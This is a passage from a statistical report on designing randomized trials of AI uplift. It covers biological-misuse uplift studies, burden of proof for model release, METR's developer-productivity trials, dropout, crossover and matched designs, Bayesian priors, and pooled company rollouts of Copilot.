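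The critics have a good case on the main question. A correction for 50 tests makes sense if researchers would report any one of them as a discovery. OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-4 helps people overall, and a single test of the total score addresses that question more directly than 50 tests of its parts. But the uncorrected result is fully convincing only if OpenAI chose total accuracy as its main outcome before seeing the data. Otherwise it is one favorable analysis among many possible ones, which is the problem the correction addresses.

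Reporting a confidence interval avoids much of this argument. OpenAI's account does not include one for total accuracy, but the footnote limits how wide it can be. If the footnote refers to the experts and to a one-sided test at the 5% level, the standard error was at most about 0.52 points, and the 95% interval was no wider than −0.2 to +1.9 (our arithmetic). If the students' scores varied as much as the experts', their interval would be roughly −0.8 to +1.3.

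A nonsignificant result can't support the phrase "at most", which claims an upper limit. Whether a gain of up to 1.9 points on a ten-point scale is mild depends on what it would let someone do. OpenAI tried to address this by treating a score of 8 as a threshold for concern and counting how many people reached it. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every question, though the differences were again not significant. OpenAI concluded that nobody yet knows how much additional access to information would be dangerous, so the trial had no agreed smallest effect of interest.

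OpenAI also had an unusual reason to keep the trial small, because every participant learned something about biological threats. It wanted to expose as few people as possible to such information without compromising the study. Recruiting several hundred more people would have given a clearer answer, but it would also have increased the risk being studied.

Two months later, Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two trials' findings should not be considered conclusive, and suggested using their limitations to design better research. The two results also contradict each other less than their summaries do. RAND found a small decrease and OpenAI a small increase, but both sets of data are compatible with a modest gain from AI.

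### Who bears the burden of proof?

Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 trials and similar studies with researchers, and seven of the studies dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. When the interval from such a study includes both no effect and a harmful one, the decision to release a model depends on whether releasing it requires evidence of safety or withholding it requires evidence of harm.

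One answer is that the developer must show that the model is safe enough. A null result then supports release only if the interval's upper limit is below a margin set in advance. The main argument for this rule is that releasing a dangerous model could contribute to many deaths, whereas putting stronger safeguards on a harmless one costs money and inconveniences users. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that false negatives in evaluations of this kind are potentially much more harmful than false positives. Anthropic followed such a rule when it released Opus 4 with stronger protections.

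The other answer is that those who want to restrict a model must show that it causes harm. No trial can prove that an effect is exactly zero, and ruling out even a moderate one may take more people than anyone can recruit. Suppose that 6.6% of novices complete a task sequence without AI, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, and that regulators want to rule out a doubling. To have an 80% chance of doing so, a trial needs about 900 people if AI has no effect and about 2,100 if AI raises the completion rate by 30% (our arithmetic). A rule that required such evidence would keep many harmless models restricted, along with their benefits to medicine and research, because the trials would be too large to run.

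A strict significance threshold, such as the 0.005 that Kelly and colleagues recommend, implicitly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims an effect. In a trial of a beneficial use, that is the company claiming a benefit, but in a trial of misuse, it is those who claim a danger. If a model is then treated as safe because the result wasn't significant, the stricter threshold makes dangerous models easier to release. Kelly and colleagues don't propose reading results this way. They ask for estimates with intervals, and they warn that underestimating AI can lead to complacency and too little investment in safety.

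Even people who accept the second answer have a reason not to treat a nonsignificant result as clearing a model. The developer often decides how large the trial is, and a smaller trial is more likely to miss a real effect. If the true effect is 0.4 SD, a trial with 10 people per arm will miss it about 87% of the time, and one with 100 per arm about 20% of the time (our arithmetic). A developer who needed only a null result would therefore do best to recruit as few people as possible. Under a rule based on the upper limit, a small trial would usually fail to clear the model, giving the developer a reason to pay for a larger one.

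Whether Hong and colleagues' trial supports release depends on who bears the burden of proof. The trial found no significant evidence that mid-2025 models helped novices complete the core sequence, which is enough for release if the burden lies with those who fear harm. If the developer has to rule out a doubling of the completion rate, the result is not enough, because the interval extends to 2.62 times. It is enough if the developer only has to rule out a tripling. Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices, so until someone sets the margin, the same data can be cited for or against release.

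## What does it cost to recruit specialists and keep them in a trial?

Ruling out even a moderate effect can take hundreds of participants. If they have to be specialists, researchers must find people who qualify, pay them enough to take part, and persuade them to stay in an arm they may dislike. METR ran into all three problems in two trials of software developers in 2025.

### From 51 volunteers to 16 developers

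For its early-2025 trial, METR advertised through professional networks and two Reddit forums, and contacted recent contributors to popular open-source projects on GitHub. Becker and colleagues report that 51 developers filled in an interest form, and that about 20 of them had enough experience with their project and were able to take part. Several dropped out early, and the results cover 16. METR stopped collecting work from three other developers, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating. It paid all three in full and excluded their tasks.

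METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It labeled 143 hours of screen recordings, which was 29% of their working time, so they worked about 490 hours in total. Their pay for that time came to roughly $74,000, or $300 per task. Each developer also spent up to five hours on calls, a survey and drawing up a list of tasks, which adds at most $12,000 (our arithmetic).

These figures leave out the researchers' own time. METR's staff trained every developer individually, held check-in calls, commented on the developers' notes and recordings, and interviewed everyone at the end. METR also paid people to label the recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. The labelers had to know how to program and to have used Cursor, and METR paid them a $250 bonus for accurate work. METR used the labels to check compliance and found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was disallowed.

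METR's experts were cheap in one respect, because they worked on tasks they already wanted to finish. The money mainly compensated them for recording their work and letting random assignment decide whether they could use AI. Experts who spend the same hours on invented tasks get nothing from the work except the pay, so they would probably want more.

Some costs depend on the number of people in a trial rather than the number of tasks, because each person needs training, calls and an interview. If AI's effect varies a lot among developers, adding developers provides more information than adding tasks, but it also raises these costs. Spreading METR's 246 tasks over 123 developers would leave pay for task time at $74,000, but other pay could rise from $12,000 to $92,000. If one in three interested developers were again included in the results, METR would also need about 390 interest forms instead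 of 51 (our arithmetic).

Researchers face most of these costs again whenever they want to test a new model. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that reviewers may ask for results with another model, as if a trial were as easy to rerun as a benchmark. Rerunning a trial would mean recruiting a new group of participants, which is often unrealistic.

### A larger trial at a third of the pay

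METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then, many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a task with little supervision. METR (2026) reported the results in February. Fifty-seven developers, with a median of ten years' experience, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (collections of code). Ten had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. METR again randomized each task, but it paid $50 an hour instead of $150. If the tasks also averaged two hours, 800 of them cost about $80,000, only slightly more than the 246 tasks in the first trial. At the old rate they would have cost $240,000 (our arithmetic).

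| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval | Standard error (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.079 |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 0.144 |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 0.063 |
| Late 2025, both groups | 57 | −6% | −16% to +5% | 0.058 |

We calculated the standard errors and the last row. For the last row, we weighted the two groups by their precision, and the result agrees with the 6% saving TFD found with one regression on all the public data.

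METR does not say how it calculated the late-2025 intervals. Both are symmetric on the log scale, apart from rounding, which is consistent with METR again using a regression on the logarithm of time. Which standard error it used is less clear. If the tasks had been as noisy as in the first trial, 800 independent tasks would give a combined standard error of about 0.044, but the published intervals imply 0.058 (our arithmetic). The tasks may have been harder to predict this time, or METR may have clustered by developer. Which explanation is right matters to anyone applying the result to other developers.

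Neither group's result is statistically significant. With these standard errors, the trial could reliably detect only savings of at least about 33% among the returning developers and 16% among the new ones. The evidence of a change between the two trials is stronger. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was 31% lower for the returning developers than for the 16 developers in the first trial, with an interval from 5% to 50% lower (our calculation, which treats the two estimates as independent).

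Based mainly on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, and the width of the intervals is only a small part of the reason.

### Why METR called the result unreliable

METR's main concern was who took part. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choice, so the trial lost many of the people who expected the most from AI. Participants chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

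These choices came before randomization, so they don't bias the comparison between arms for the tasks developers submitted. But the result applies only to people and tasks for which giving up AI was tolerable. METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the saving, which is reasonable if developers can tell where AI helps most. The first trial suggests they can to some extent.

METR adds that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The bias could still be large. If AI saved 6% on the tasks that developers submitted and 40% on a third of all tasks that they withheld, the overall saving would be 19% (our arithmetic). Nobody knows what share of tasks is missing, because the 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld something.

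Unfinished tasks are a more serious flaw because developers abandon them after learning whether they can use AI. Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish a task when AI was disallowed, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the hardest AI-disallowed tasks, the remaining ones were easier than the AI-allowed tasks, and AI looked less useful than it was. In the first trial, the numbers of unfinished tasks were nearly equal, with three developers leaving seven AI-disallowed tasks unfinished and four leaving six AI-allowed ones.

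The recorded times were another problem. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also reported that the quality of their finished work differed between the arms, for example in how many tests they wrote.

#### Why more tasks would not have helped

Suppose AI cuts completion time by 36% on half of tasks and makes no difference on the other half, which gives an average saving of 20% on the log scale. If developers submit all the tasks where AI makes no difference but withhold half of those where it helps, the average saving among submitted tasks is only 14%. The trial's estimates will center on 14% however large the trial is.

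| Tasks | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval includes the true 20% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 26% saving to no change | 84% |
| 1,000 | 20% to 7% saving | 52% |
| 4,000 | 17% to 10% saving | 3% |

We calculated these figures with the same noise as in METR's first trial. The interval includes the true value most of the time with 250 tasks but almost never with 4,000, because it is much narrower. The larger trial therefore looks more precise but is more misleading. At two hours per task and $50 an hour, pay would come to $25,000 for the smallest trial and $400,000 for the largest.

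#### The price of working without AI

METR believes that developers became more selective mainly because they expected more from AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed. The pay fell while the tools were improving, so the trial can't separate the two causes.

A METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, run from February to April, gives a rough idea of how much people would want in return for giving up AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence. The question was hypothetical, an AI model estimated the salaries, and the answers varied so much that some people offered more than their whole salary.

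For someone who earns $100 an hour, 29% is $29, which METR's $50 would more than cover. But a developer also loses time when a task is randomly assigned to be done without AI. If the task takes two hours with AI and twenty without it, the developer works 18 extra hours. METR would pay $900 for those hours, half of what they are worth at $100 an hour (our arithmetic), so it makes sense for that developer to withhold the task.

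Researchers pay for those hours too. METR calls randomized trials "very expensive" and suggests that they may become more so as the extra effort of working without AI grows. The median respondent in its survey claimed to work three times as fast with AI. If that were true, and tasks took two hours with AI and six without, a trial of 246 tasks split evenly would need about 980 hours of work, compared with 490 if every task took two hours. At the first trial's rate, that would cost roughly $148,000. METR suspects that such self-reports are too high. By our arithmetic, an effect that large would show up clearly within about a dozen tasks, so the main obstacle would be finding developers willing to do half of them without AI.

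### What happens when other people stand in for the specialists

Most experts ignore requests from researchers they don't know. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed about its survey responded, although it paid most participants an average of $200. A trial that takes 20 hours or more would probably attract fewer.

Many researchers therefore recruit substitutes. Paskov and colleagues interviewed one who had studied AI in legal work using law students, because the budget didn't cover practicing lawyers. Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals or domain experts, whose motives and constraints are different. Other researchers do recruit real specialists but hand-pick a small group to reduce variation or dropout, and accept that it represents the profession less well.

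Recruiting cheaper participants allows a larger sample and a more precise estimate, but the estimate applies to a different group. Suppose a trial has $60,000 to pay participants, and each person works for five hours in only one arm. If lawyers cost $300 an hour and students cost $50, the budget covers 40 lawyers or 240 students. The minimum detectable effect is about 0.9 SD with lawyers and 0.36 SD with students.

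A trial of 240 students estimates how much AI helps lawyers better than a trial of 40 lawyers only if AI's effects on the two groups are close enough. The standard error is 0.32 SD with 40 lawyers and 0.13 SD with 240 students. The student trial's bias is the difference between the two effects, and adding its square to the squared standard error gives a break-even point of √(0.32² − 0.13²), or about 0.29 SD. The student trial will usually come closer to the true effect on lawyers if the difference is smaller than that, and the lawyer trial will if it is larger (our arithmetic).

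A trial of students alone cannot show which case applies. If AI raises students' scores by 0.5 SD and lawyers' by 0.2 SD, a typical interval from the student trial runs from about 0.25 to 0.75 SD, which includes the true effect for students but not for lawyers.

The direction of the error is sometimes predictable. Becker and colleagues note that earlier research tends to find larger benefits for less experienced workers. If that holds for legal work, a trial on law students would overstate how useful AI is to lawyers. A trial on students could instead understate the benefit in work where people need expertise to notice an AI's mistakes. Familiarity with AI also matters. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might do well with it after six months of learning. Students and senior lawyers may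 differ as much in their familiarity with AI as in their knowledge of law.

A result from law students can still inform a decision about lawyers if the researchers explain why the two groups should respond alike. Paskov and colleagues warn that readers extrapolate too confidently when researchers don't clearly state the limits on generalizing their results, especially where policy depends on rare or hostile behavior rather than on the average user.

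### How many people to enroll when some will leave

If a share *d* of participants leaves without providing a result, a trial that needs *n* results has to enroll

*n* / (1 − *d*)

people. A between-person trial needs about 200 people to detect an effect of 0.4 SD. If 20% leave, it has to enroll 250, and if 40% leave, 333. People who leave near the end cost almost as much as those who finish.

The number of people needed rises faster when participants stay in the trial but stop using the AI, which dilutes the measured effect just as AI use in the control arm does. If a fifth of the AI arm stops, the trial needs about 313 people (our arithmetic, assuming those who stop get no benefit). Researchers can't avoid this by leaving those people out of the analysis, because they may differ from the people who kept using the AI.

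The formula assumes that the people who leave are like those who stay. Suppose AI has no effect on scores, each arm starts with 100 people, and the lowest-scoring fifth of the no-AI arm quits because the work is too frustrating. The average score of the remaining 80 is then 0.35 SD higher than that of the original 100. Nobody leaves the AI arm, so AI appears to lower scores by 0.35 SD. About three out of four such trials would find a statistically significant harm (our arithmetic, assuming that scores follow a bell curve). Enrolling more people would make this false result more likely.

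If the lowest-scoring fifth left both arms, both averages would rise by 0.35 SD and the expected difference between them would still be zero, so the dropout would not bias the trial toward either arm. The trial would lose precision, though, and its result would apply only to people who persist. Equal dropout numbers, as in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, make bias less likely but don't rule it out, because people who are struggling might leave one arm while the busiest people leave the other.

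Researchers can estimate how much dropouts could change a result by assuming first that all of them would have failed, then that all would have passed. Suppose a trial assigns 50 people to each arm, and ten leave the no-AI arm. If 25 of 50 people pass a test with AI and 20 of the remaining 40 pass without it, both observed pass rates are 50%. With all 50 people counted, the pass rate without AI would be 40% if the ten dropouts had failed and 60% if they had passed, so the effect of AI could range from a 10-point gain to a 10-point loss. This range is in addition to the uncertainty from chance, and it would be the same in a trial ten times as large if the same share of people left.

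Human baselines, which measure how long people take to do a task without AI, can also suffer from dropout. METR uses them to judge how long a task an AI model can complete. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the people METR timed could drop a task if they were making no progress, and METR mostly cut them off at eight hours. It then averaged only the times of successful attempts. These limits reduce the cost of each attempt but leave the slowest people out of the average. If half of all qualified people would need more than eight hours for a task, the typical successful attempt would take about 5.7 hours, although the typical person needs eight. The researchers would also pay for two attempts, on average, for each usable time. This is our arithmetic, and it assumes that the logarithms of people's times follow a bell curve with an SD of 0.5.

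## Which designs get more information from few experts?

When specialists are expensive and many decline to take part, researchers have to learn more from each one who agrees. A between-person trial with one task per person needs about 200 people to detect an effect of 0.4 SD. Researchers can lower that number by removing noise, measuring each person more often, or adding information from outside the trial.

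### Baseline scores

A baseline score is a person's result on a similar task before random assignment. Researchers add it to the regression to compare people who started at the same level. If the baseline predicts a share R² of the variance in final scores, the required sample shrinks to 1 − R² times its original size. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, R² is 0.36, and a trial that would have needed 200 people needs 0.64 × 200 = 128. METR's forecasts improved precision in the same way.

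The gain can be much larger when past data predict the outcome well. *Power Analysis for Experiments with Clustered Data, Ratio Metrics, and Regression* (2024) reports that adjusting for past data cut the variance of a key metric in product experiments by a median of 66%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.81 between past data and the outcome. Trials of experts will usually gain less, partly because experts resemble each other. Suppose a baseline test correlates at 0.6 with final scores among people of all skill levels. If a trial admits only people whose baseline scores have half the standard deviation, the correlation falls to about 0.35 and the variance reduction falls from 36% to 12% (our arithmetic).

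Researchers sometimes subtract the baseline from the final score instead of adjusting for it. This adds the baseline's noise to the result. At a correlation of 0.6 the trial needs 160 people, and below 0.5 it needs more than if they had ignored the baseline. Adjusting for many characteristics at once also makes the estimate less precise in a small trial. With 24 people, one characteristic that doesn't predict the final score raises the variance of the estimate by about 5%, and eight raise it by about 60% (our arithmetic).

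### More outcomes per person

Researchers can also measure each person several times after assignment and average the results. *Beyond baseline and follow-up* (McKenzie, 2012) recommends this for noisy outcomes that change a lot from month to month, such as business profits. For stable outcomes such as test scores, one baseline and one follow-up are enough.

The next table shows how many people each design needs to detect an effect of 0.4 SD, depending on how strongly a person's scores on two tasks correlate. In the last row, each person does one task in each arm.

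| Design | Tasks per person | People needed, correlation 0.2 | People needed, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Baseline and one outcome | 2 | 192 | 128 |
| Two outcomes, no baseline | 2 | 120 | 160 |
| Baseline and two outcomes | 3 | 112 | 88 |
| One task with AI and one without | 2 | 80 | 40 |

We calculated these figures assuming that the correlation is the same for every pair of tasks, that AI helps everyone equally, and that work in one arm does not affect work in the other. If each person does two tasks, it is better to use the first as a baseline when the correlation is above 0.5 and as a second outcome when it is below 0.5.

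Measuring each expert more often increases power only if the extra measurements cover a longer period or reduce measurement error. In the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, McKenzie explains that three monthly profit figures give the same power as one accurate figure for the whole quarter. For the same reason, adding a second three-hour task improves an estimate of total time, but timing each hour of the first task separately does not.

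Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2020), in *Panel data and experimental design*, object to the assumption of a constant correlation between rounds, because results from neighboring weeks usually resemble each other more than results months apart. They tested McKenzie's formula for before-and-after comparisons on simulated and real data, and found that it produced trials with far too much power when there were few rounds and far too little when there were many. In a long trial, early rounds predict late ones less well than the formula assumes, and consecutive rounds provide partly the same information. If an expert is stuck on one hard problem for a month, the four weekly scores provide much less information than their number suggests. Researchers can reduce the problem by estimating the correlations from existing data on similar work.

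### Crossover designs

In a crossover trial, each person works both with and without AI, in random order. Half the participants start with AI, so general practice and fatigue affect both arms equally. In the table above, this design needs only 40 people at a correlation of 0.6 because it removes stable differences in skill and uses both of each person's tasks to measure AI's effect.

The main risk of a crossover design is carry-over. If people who start with AI keep half of its benefit when they continue without it, the estimate shrinks to 75% of the true effect. Researchers could test for this by checking whether people who started with AI have higher total scores, but with 40 people and a true effect of 0.4 SD, the test would have only about 6% power. They could also discard everyone's second task, but that leaves an ordinary between-person trial of 40 people with a minimum detectable effect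 of about 0.9 SD (our arithmetic). A crossover design therefore suits work where researchers have good reason beforehand to expect little carry-over, such as unrelated tasks that experts already know how to do, and is a poor choice for studying learning.

### Matched pairs and rerandomization

Random assignment can put most of the stronger experts in one arm. To prevent this, researchers can rank participants by baseline score, pair neighbors, and flip a coin to decide which member of each pair goes to which arm. Bai (2022), in *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials*, proves that a certain matched-pair design gives the most precise estimate of any stratified design that assigns half the participants to each arm. In an important special case, the best pairing uses only the baseline outcome.

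*Rerandomization* is another way to balance the arms. Researchers draw an assignment, check whether the arms look alike, and redraw if they don't. *In pursuit of balance*, by Bruhn and McKenzie, compared methods in simulations and found that they performed similarly in samples of 300 or more. In smaller samples with stable outcomes, matching and stratification did better than the other methods, including rerandomization. Kelly and colleagues recommend assigning people within blocks of similar AI literacy and expertise whenever a trial has fewer than 500 participants.

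The analysis has to account for how participants were assigned. If researchers match participants on a baseline that correlates at 0.6 with the outcome but then use the ordinary formula, which ignores the matching, they report a standard error about 25% too large (our arithmetic) and hide the precision they gained. Matching and baseline adjustment remove much of the same noise, so using both helps less than the sum of their separate gains. In a trial of 24 people that already adjusts for the baseline, perfect balance would reduce the variance by only about another 5%.

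Pairs lose more comparisons to dropout than larger groups do. If 20% of participants leave at random, 36% of pairs lose at least one member and no longer provide a comparison. McKenzie recommends groups of four in the World Bank's *My practical tips for designing and analyzing powerful experiments*. With two people per arm in each group, the same dropout rate would leave about 8% of groups with no one in at least one arm (our arithmetic).

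### Similar participants and a stronger treatment

The World Bank's *Seven ways to improve statistical power in your experiment without increasing n* describes how a smaller sample can have more power. In McKenzie's hypothetical example, 300 young people apply for job training. Their monthly incomes average $1,200 with an SD of $800, and a trial of all 300 has 74% power to detect a 20% increase. If researchers exclude the 20 highest and 10 lowest earners and the SD drops to $500, power rises to 95%.

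A drop that large requires a few extreme earners. If incomes followed a bell curve, removing the same 30 people would lower the SD only to about $630 and raise power to about 85% (our arithmetic). Working times have long upper tails, so a trial of expert work could gain a lot of power by excluding tasks likely to take weeks. The trial would then not measure AI's effect on such tasks, where AI may matter most.

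McKenzie's own trial of management consulting in India applied this approach to 28 textile plants belonging to only 17 firms. The plants all made the same kind of cloth in the same city, each treated firm received 781 hours of consulting, and the researchers had about 100 weeks of data, partly from machine logs. In a comparable trial of AI, researchers might train experts thoroughly before they start and help them throughout. The trial would then measure the effect of AI with intensive support, which is probably larger than the effect of a license alone.

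### Several graders and smaller steps

Disagreement between graders adds noise that researchers can reduce without recruiting more participants. If one grader's scores have a reliability of 0.6, a trial that would need 200 participants with perfectly reliable scores needs about 333. Averaging two graders' scores raises the reliability to 0.75 and lowers the requirement to 267, and adding a third grader lowers it to 244 (our arithmetic). Each additional grader reduces the requirement by less than the one before.

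This assumes that graders make unrelated errors. If they all give extra credit for fluent prose, averaging their scores doesn't remove that error, which favors the AI arm. Kelly and colleagues recommend removing identifying information, shuffling the order of the work, and using graders who have no other role in the study. Graders may still recognize AI-assisted writing, so a rubric should reward correct results over presentation.

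Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested scoring parts of a complex task separately, to keep information that a single final result would lose. Ten steps of one task usually give less information than ten separate tasks, because an early mistake affects every later step. The choice of steps also matters because, as McKenzie notes, effects are easier to detect early in a causal chain. For example, AI's effect on how many experiments a scientist runs in a week will be easier to detect than its effect on discoveries, but the effect on experiments is weaker evidence about discoveries.

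### Planned interim looks

In a *sequential* trial, researchers analyze the results at planned points and stop early if the evidence is strong enough. They need a stricter threshold at each look, because every look is another chance of a false positive. Testing at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end gives a false positive rate of about 8%. The common O'Brien–Fleming rule keeps this rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.005 halfway and 0.048 at the end.

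That protection raises the maximum sample only from 200 people to 202. If the true effect is 0.4 SD, about one trial in five stops halfway, and the average sample is 181. If it is 0.8 SD, nearly nine in ten stop halfway, and the average is 113 (our arithmetic). Sequential designs therefore save the most experts when the true effect is larger than the one researchers planned for.

Trials that stop early exaggerate the effect. With 101 people, an estimate has to reach 0.56 SD for the trial to stop halfway. If the true effect is 0.4 SD, the average estimate from trials that stop there is 0.67 SD (our arithmetic). Interim looks also save little when all the experts work during the same few weeks, because researchers need results while they are still recruiting. If recruitment takes months, the AI may change in the meantime. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw a model start refusing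 more requests after an unannounced update, and the old version was no longer available. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends.

### Bayesian hierarchical models

The random-slopes model that TFD fitted to METR's later data is one kind of *hierarchical* model, and Hong and colleagues used another to combine results from different tasks. Such models pull individual estimates toward the group average, which is called *partial pooling*. If the spread of true effects is τ and the standard error of one person's estimate is s, the person keeps a share

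w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

of their distance from the average. In METR's early-2025 trial, s was about 0.32. Assume that τ is 0.2, which gives w = 0.28, and take a developer whose own tasks suggest that AI saved 30% of their time. The group average was a 19% slowdown. Partial pooling changes this developer's estimate from a 30% saving to a 3% slowdown, and the 95% interval from (−63%, +31%) to (−26%, +43%) (our arithmetic, treating the group average as known). Most of the apparent saving was probably chance.

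Partial pooling makes individual estimates more accurate but adds almost no information about the average. To learn more about the average from the same 16 people, researchers need a *prior*, a statement of which effects were plausible before the trial. The next table combines METR's estimate with four possible priors. We used a standard error of 0.093, which again assumes a spread of 0.2 among developers.

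| Prior for the average change in time | 95% range of the prior | Estimate after the trial | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | −86% to +610% | +19% | −1% to +43% |
| Probably a small effect in either direction | −18% to +22% | +10% | −4% to +26% |
| A 21% saving, as at Google, held loosely | −47% to +17% | +11% | −6% to +31% |
| A 24% saving, as the developers forecast, held firmly | −38% to −8% | −3% | −15% to +11% |

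The second prior narrows the interval from 44 percentage points to 30. By our arithmetic, it carries about as much weight as data from 14 more developers. Researchers have to justify giving the prior that weight, because the trial didn't include those extra developers.

The second prior is reasonable because, according to evidence cited by Kelly and colleagues, replications in the social and behavioral sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals. This supports pulling a surprising first estimate toward zero. The fourth is much harder to defend. McKenzie suggests asking experts or participants for their priors, but METR's participants forecast their own results so badly that averaging their forecast with the data makes little sense. Researchers can make a prior easier to judge by publishing it before they collect data, stating how many participants' worth of data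 it counts for, and reporting the results under at least one alternative prior.

### METR's alternatives

Developers' reluctance to work without AI made METR's second trial unreliable. In February 2026, METR listed six other ways to study the effect of AI on software work, three of which are experiments.

The first is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay. METR expects better compliance, which would reduce the selection problem. The design has no statistical advantage otherwise, and it loses precision if each developer completes fewer tasks. If 57 developers did eight tasks each instead of 14, the smallest detectable saving would rise from 12% to 15% (our calculation, assuming the same noise as in METR's first trial). That small loss of precision is worth accepting if developers stop withholding the tasks where AI helps most.

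If METR or other researchers assigned a fixed set of tasks, developers could not withhold any. Fixed tasks can also increase power because everyone does the same work, so differences in task length and difficulty no longer add noise. However, developers would no longer be working on code they know well, a few tasks cannot represent a whole profession, and people who refuse to work without AI would still not take part.

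Randomizing developers instead of tasks lowers power, as METR acknowledges. A trial with 57 developers and 800 tasks can detect a 12% saving if it randomizes tasks. With each developer in only one arm, the smallest detectable saving would be 17% if differences between developers caused 10% of the noise, and 24% if they caused 30% (our arithmetic, assuming that AI has the same effect on everyone). Developers would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, since they would know in advance whether they could use AI. But METR expects more developers to decline to take part, because those assigned to work without AI would have to do so for the whole trial.

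The other three options are observational data, questionnaires and tests of AI agents working alone. All can produce far more data at lower cost, but none randomly assigns people to work with or without AI. Developers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and self-reported savings can be badly wrong. Tests of agents measure what the AI can do, not how much it helps someone. These methods reduce uncertainty from chance but add uncertainties that are harder to measure.

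### Pooling trials that share tasks

If no team can recruit 200 specialists, ten teams might each recruit 24. One such trial has a standard error of 0.41 SD, but the ten combined have a standard error of 0.13 SD if AI has the same effect in every trial. If the effect varies between trials with an SD of 0.2, the combined standard error rises to 0.14 SD, and the combined trials can still detect an effect of 0.4 SD (our arithmetic).

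Small trials are hard to combine when each uses its own tasks and scoring. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed that a consortium of organizations contribute to shared task libraries, and one expected "huge economies of scale". The trials would also need similar control conditions, because the measured effect of AI may depend on whether it is compared with a web search or a human adviser. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to report averages, standard deviations, group sizes and the variation in individual effects, so that others can combine the results.

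Every team has to publish its results, whatever they show. If only significant results are published, the combined estimate will be as exaggerated as they are, with a misleadingly narrow interval. A shared task library also needs to keep some tasks private, because once solutions are public, participants can look them up and developers may train models on them. Researchers should not treat trials of different model generations as repeats of one experiment.

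### Phased rollouts and Cui and colleagues' three experiments

Companies often introduce new software to one group at a time. If the order is random, the groups still waiting form a control arm. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called such rollouts an underused opportunity, because companies usually can't give a new tool to everyone at once. The participants are specialists doing their normal jobs, and nobody has to recruit or pay them for the study.

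*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed three company experiments with the 2022–2023 version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that then mainly completed code as developers typed. Microsoft gave a random group of its developers access eight months before the rest, and Accenture did the same five months before the rest. A third, unnamed company gave all its teams access in random order within about six weeks. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests per week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points.

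The 95% interval is therefore about 6% to 46%, and the minimum detectable effect is 29%, which is larger than the estimate (our arithmetic). METR's interval for 16 developers, from +2% to +39%, is slightly narrower. The comparison is loose because METR measured time on individual tasks and its interval describes only those 16 developers, but it shows how little we can infer about precision from the number of participants.

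| Company | Developers | Estimated increase | Standard error | 95% interval | Weight in the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | 27% | 12.9 | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 320 | 18% | 18.7 | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Unnamed company | 3,054 | 54% | 42.6 | −30% to 138% | 6% |

We calculated the intervals and weights. (The sample sizes listed for the three companies total slightly more than 4,867.) The unnamed company had nearly ten times as many developers as Accenture but contributed a fifth as much information, because its treatment and control arms differed for only a few weeks.

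Slow adoption weakened the Microsoft experiment. Only 8.5% of the developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the experiment in April because developers in the control group also wanted access. To estimate the effect on users, Cui and colleagues in effect divided the difference between the arms by the difference in adoption. If the offer raises adoption by 40 percentage points, this division multiplies both the effect and its standard error by 2.5. Output also varied greatly. Developers often completed no pull requests in a week, and at Microsoft they averaged 0.9 per week with an SD of 1.5.

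A second analysis combines random assignment with differences in when developers chose to start using Copilot. It gives a much more precise estimate of 6.2%, with a standard error of 1.7. When developers chose to start may coincide with other changes in their work, so Cui and colleagues consider the experimental estimates more credible. The two intervals overlap, so the data don't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

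Accenture abandoned another experiment after layoffs affected 42% of its participants. Cui and colleagues had to make assumptions about who used Copilot in it, and estimated a 39% decrease with a standard error of 37 points. Including this experiment lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%. A company could get a clearer answer by training developers before the rollout, keeping the waiting groups without the tool for longer, and adjusting for each developer's earlier output. However, a longer wait will put more pressure on the company to give everyone access.

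### What no design repairs

Better measurement cannot replace independent experts, because the number of experts in a trial limits how much it can show about the rest of their profession. A prior can narrow the interval, but only by adding someone's judgment about experts outside the sample.

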